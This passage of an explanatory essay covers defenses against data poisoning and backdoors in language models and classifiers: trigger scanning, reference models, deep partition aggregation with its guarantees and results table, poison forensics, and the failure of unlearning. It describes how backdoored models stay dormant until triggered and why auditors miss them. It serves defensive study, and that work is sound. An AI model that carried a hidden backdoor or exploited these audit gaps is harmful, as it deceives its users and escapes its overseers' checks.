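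A much simpler method did work. The researchers tried each of about 24,000 candidate strings on some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they set off the bad behavior. Wherever the backdoor was effective, the real trigger stood out. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and an auditor wouldn't know what to include. Testing every individual token is feasible, since 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts make 3.6 million answers, but testing pairs of tokens would mean 576 million candidates.

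The second study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested another team's scanner, which samples text from a suspect model in the hope that it will reproduce some of the poisoned data it memorized. It reports that only one of 512 samples from a newly built model was related to the model's backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered a single backdoor, triggered by a style of writing rather than a fixed phrase, so the scanner may well do better on others. Still, a developer's own tests are unlikely to turn up a result like this.

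As with morphs, a hidden test for backdoors covers only the attacks that testers thought of. Backdoors also pose a more basic problem because, according to a finding that NIST cites, they can't be distinguished from naturally occurring patterns in the data without some assumption about the attack. An image that blends two people is a morph whatever its maker intended, but whether unusual behavior in a model counts as a backdoor can depend on who put it there and why, and those facts aren't in the model's parameters.

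### Looking for a second source

A live photo makes morphs much easier to detect because it shows whom the passport photo should resemble. To substitute for such a reference when defending training data, developers have tried keeping a small set of trusted data, comparing a suspect model with one they believe to be clean, and looking for agreement between sources.

Reese and colleagues report that scanners that look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters did best on smaller models when clean and poisoned reference models were available. The NSA suggests trusting a captioned picture from the web only if the picture and caption appear together on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites.

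Requiring several sources to agree before accepting training data helps only if the sources are independent. Websites copy from one another, so ten appearances of a caption may all come from one person. The rule would also remove much legitimate material that appears in only one place, including most of what makes a large collection worth having.

Hughes and colleagues object to the whole approach because they consider it unrealistic to assume an auditor has a clean reference model or a trusted dataset. The poisoned data may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and a model downloaded from the internet usually comes without its training data. A reference model trained on the same web text could also contain the same backdoor, just as an archive of photos supplied by applicants could contain an earlier copy of the same morph.

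This lesson applies less well to language models than the other four, because even a perfectly clean reference model would be less useful than a live photo. A morphed passport photo contains the second person's features every time a gate compares it with a live face. But a backdoored model may answer every question an auditor asks as well as the clean model does, because the backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

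### Deep partition aggregation, a defense with a guarantee

Comparing models is more powerful when the developer trains them on separate data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea to build a defense that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k parts, using nothing but the example's own content.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part.
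3. Each classifier votes on a new image, and the label with the most votes wins.

An inserted example goes into one part, so it can corrupt only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of inserted examples that cannot change the result is therefore about

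(a − b) / 2

With 600 votes to 300, the result stays the same after 149 switches. A 150th switch would tie the vote at 450 each, so the result would then stay the same only if the original label wins ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another that may belong in a different part.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the poisoned data looks like, so defenders don't have to recognize it or test against unfamiliar kinds. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data.

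Levine and Feizi's results show the tradeoff. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still guaranteed to be labeled correctly.

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy with no poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
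| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that a classifier trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and 3,000 such classifiers voting together do well. Animals and vehicles are harder. Ordinary classifiers trained on all 50,000 animal and vehicle images routinely exceed 90 percent accuracy, so the developer gives up more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against nine poisoned images. Splitting the training data into more parts made the results worse, because weak classifiers rarely agree by a wide margin.

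In a second version of the defense, Levine and Feizi trusted the images and assumed that an adversary could change only the labels. Each classifier could then learn from all the images, and the defense withstood 392 changed labels on the animal and vehicle images with 89 percent accuracy. This is probably the strongest numerical evidence in this research for using a trusted source, although it covers a narrower kind of attack.

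Later work has improved the method without removing the drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as much as possible from little data.

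These results are for classifiers. There are several reasons to doubt that the method would transfer easily to language models, though they are inferred from how the method works rather than from experiments.

The guarantee can never cover more poisoned documents than half the number of parts, so withstanding 250 would take at least 500 models that all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, while their smallest model was trained on 12 billion. Models trained on so little text would perform poorly, and the developer would have to run all 500 for every answer.

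Voting is also awkward for language models. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but if 500 language models answered an open question, most answers would get only one vote. The models could vote on each token in turn, but a long answer would then be only as safe as its closest vote.

A developer might instead start with one pretrained model and divide only the fine-tuning data. This would take far less compute, but it would leave any poison from pretraining in every voting model.

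### Dealing with poison already in the model

New photo rules don't remove morphs from passports already issued, which can stay valid for up to ten years. Developers face the same problem when they discover poisoned training data only after releasing the model.

Defenders first have to notice an attack. The NSA tells operators to watch for abrupt changes in a model's performance, since gradual decline is more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data. This makes sense for attacks on general accuracy, but a backdoor doesn't change performance until someone uses its trigger.

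Once someone has noticed the bad behavior, investigators can try to trace it to particular training examples. NIST calls this poison forensics. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can start from just one affected test example. Provenance records would help even if they had failed to keep the poison out, because a developer who finds one bad document could check everything else from the same supplier. German investigators who find a morph can likewise check the photographer's other pictures.

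Retraining without the poisoned data is the surest remedy, but it is expensive and works only if investigators find enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison the investigators miss can reintroduce the backdoor. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents got in and investigators found 700. The remaining 300 would be more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' simplest backdoor.

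Unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) evaluated eight such methods in tests covering image classifiers and language models. Even when given the exact set of poisoned examples, none of the methods could undo every kind of poisoning tested.

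In one test, the researchers used a harmless kind of poison, adding faint random noise to some training examples and keeping a copy of the noise. If a model had forgotten those examples, its response to small changes in the originals should have been unrelated to the saved noise. The two were still related after unlearning, and the researchers concluded that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining."

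Other results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabeled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's ordinary accuracy. Schoepf and Foster's method, designed for cases in which investigators have found only some of the poison, reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for an earlier method. But *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can still be distinguished from retrained ones even when all the data are clean, so complete removal may be hard to achieve.

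Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. They also mention that trying to remove one usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, so a developer who acts on a false alarm damages a clean model for no benefit. Replacing a passport photo has no comparable drawback.

A poisoned model that runs only on its developer's computers can do harm for less time than a fraudulent passport, because developers replace their models far more often than every ten years. But the next model may learn from the same text and be poisoned too. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because a state can cancel a passport by reporting its number, while a developer has no way to recall the copies on other people's machines.

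Since nobody can be sure that a model is clean, NIST also recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding software to limit what a bad output can do. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval before it sends money could still have a backdoor, but an attacker who triggered it would achieve less. Border officers do something similar when they take a fingerprint from a traveler whose face has already matched the passport photo.
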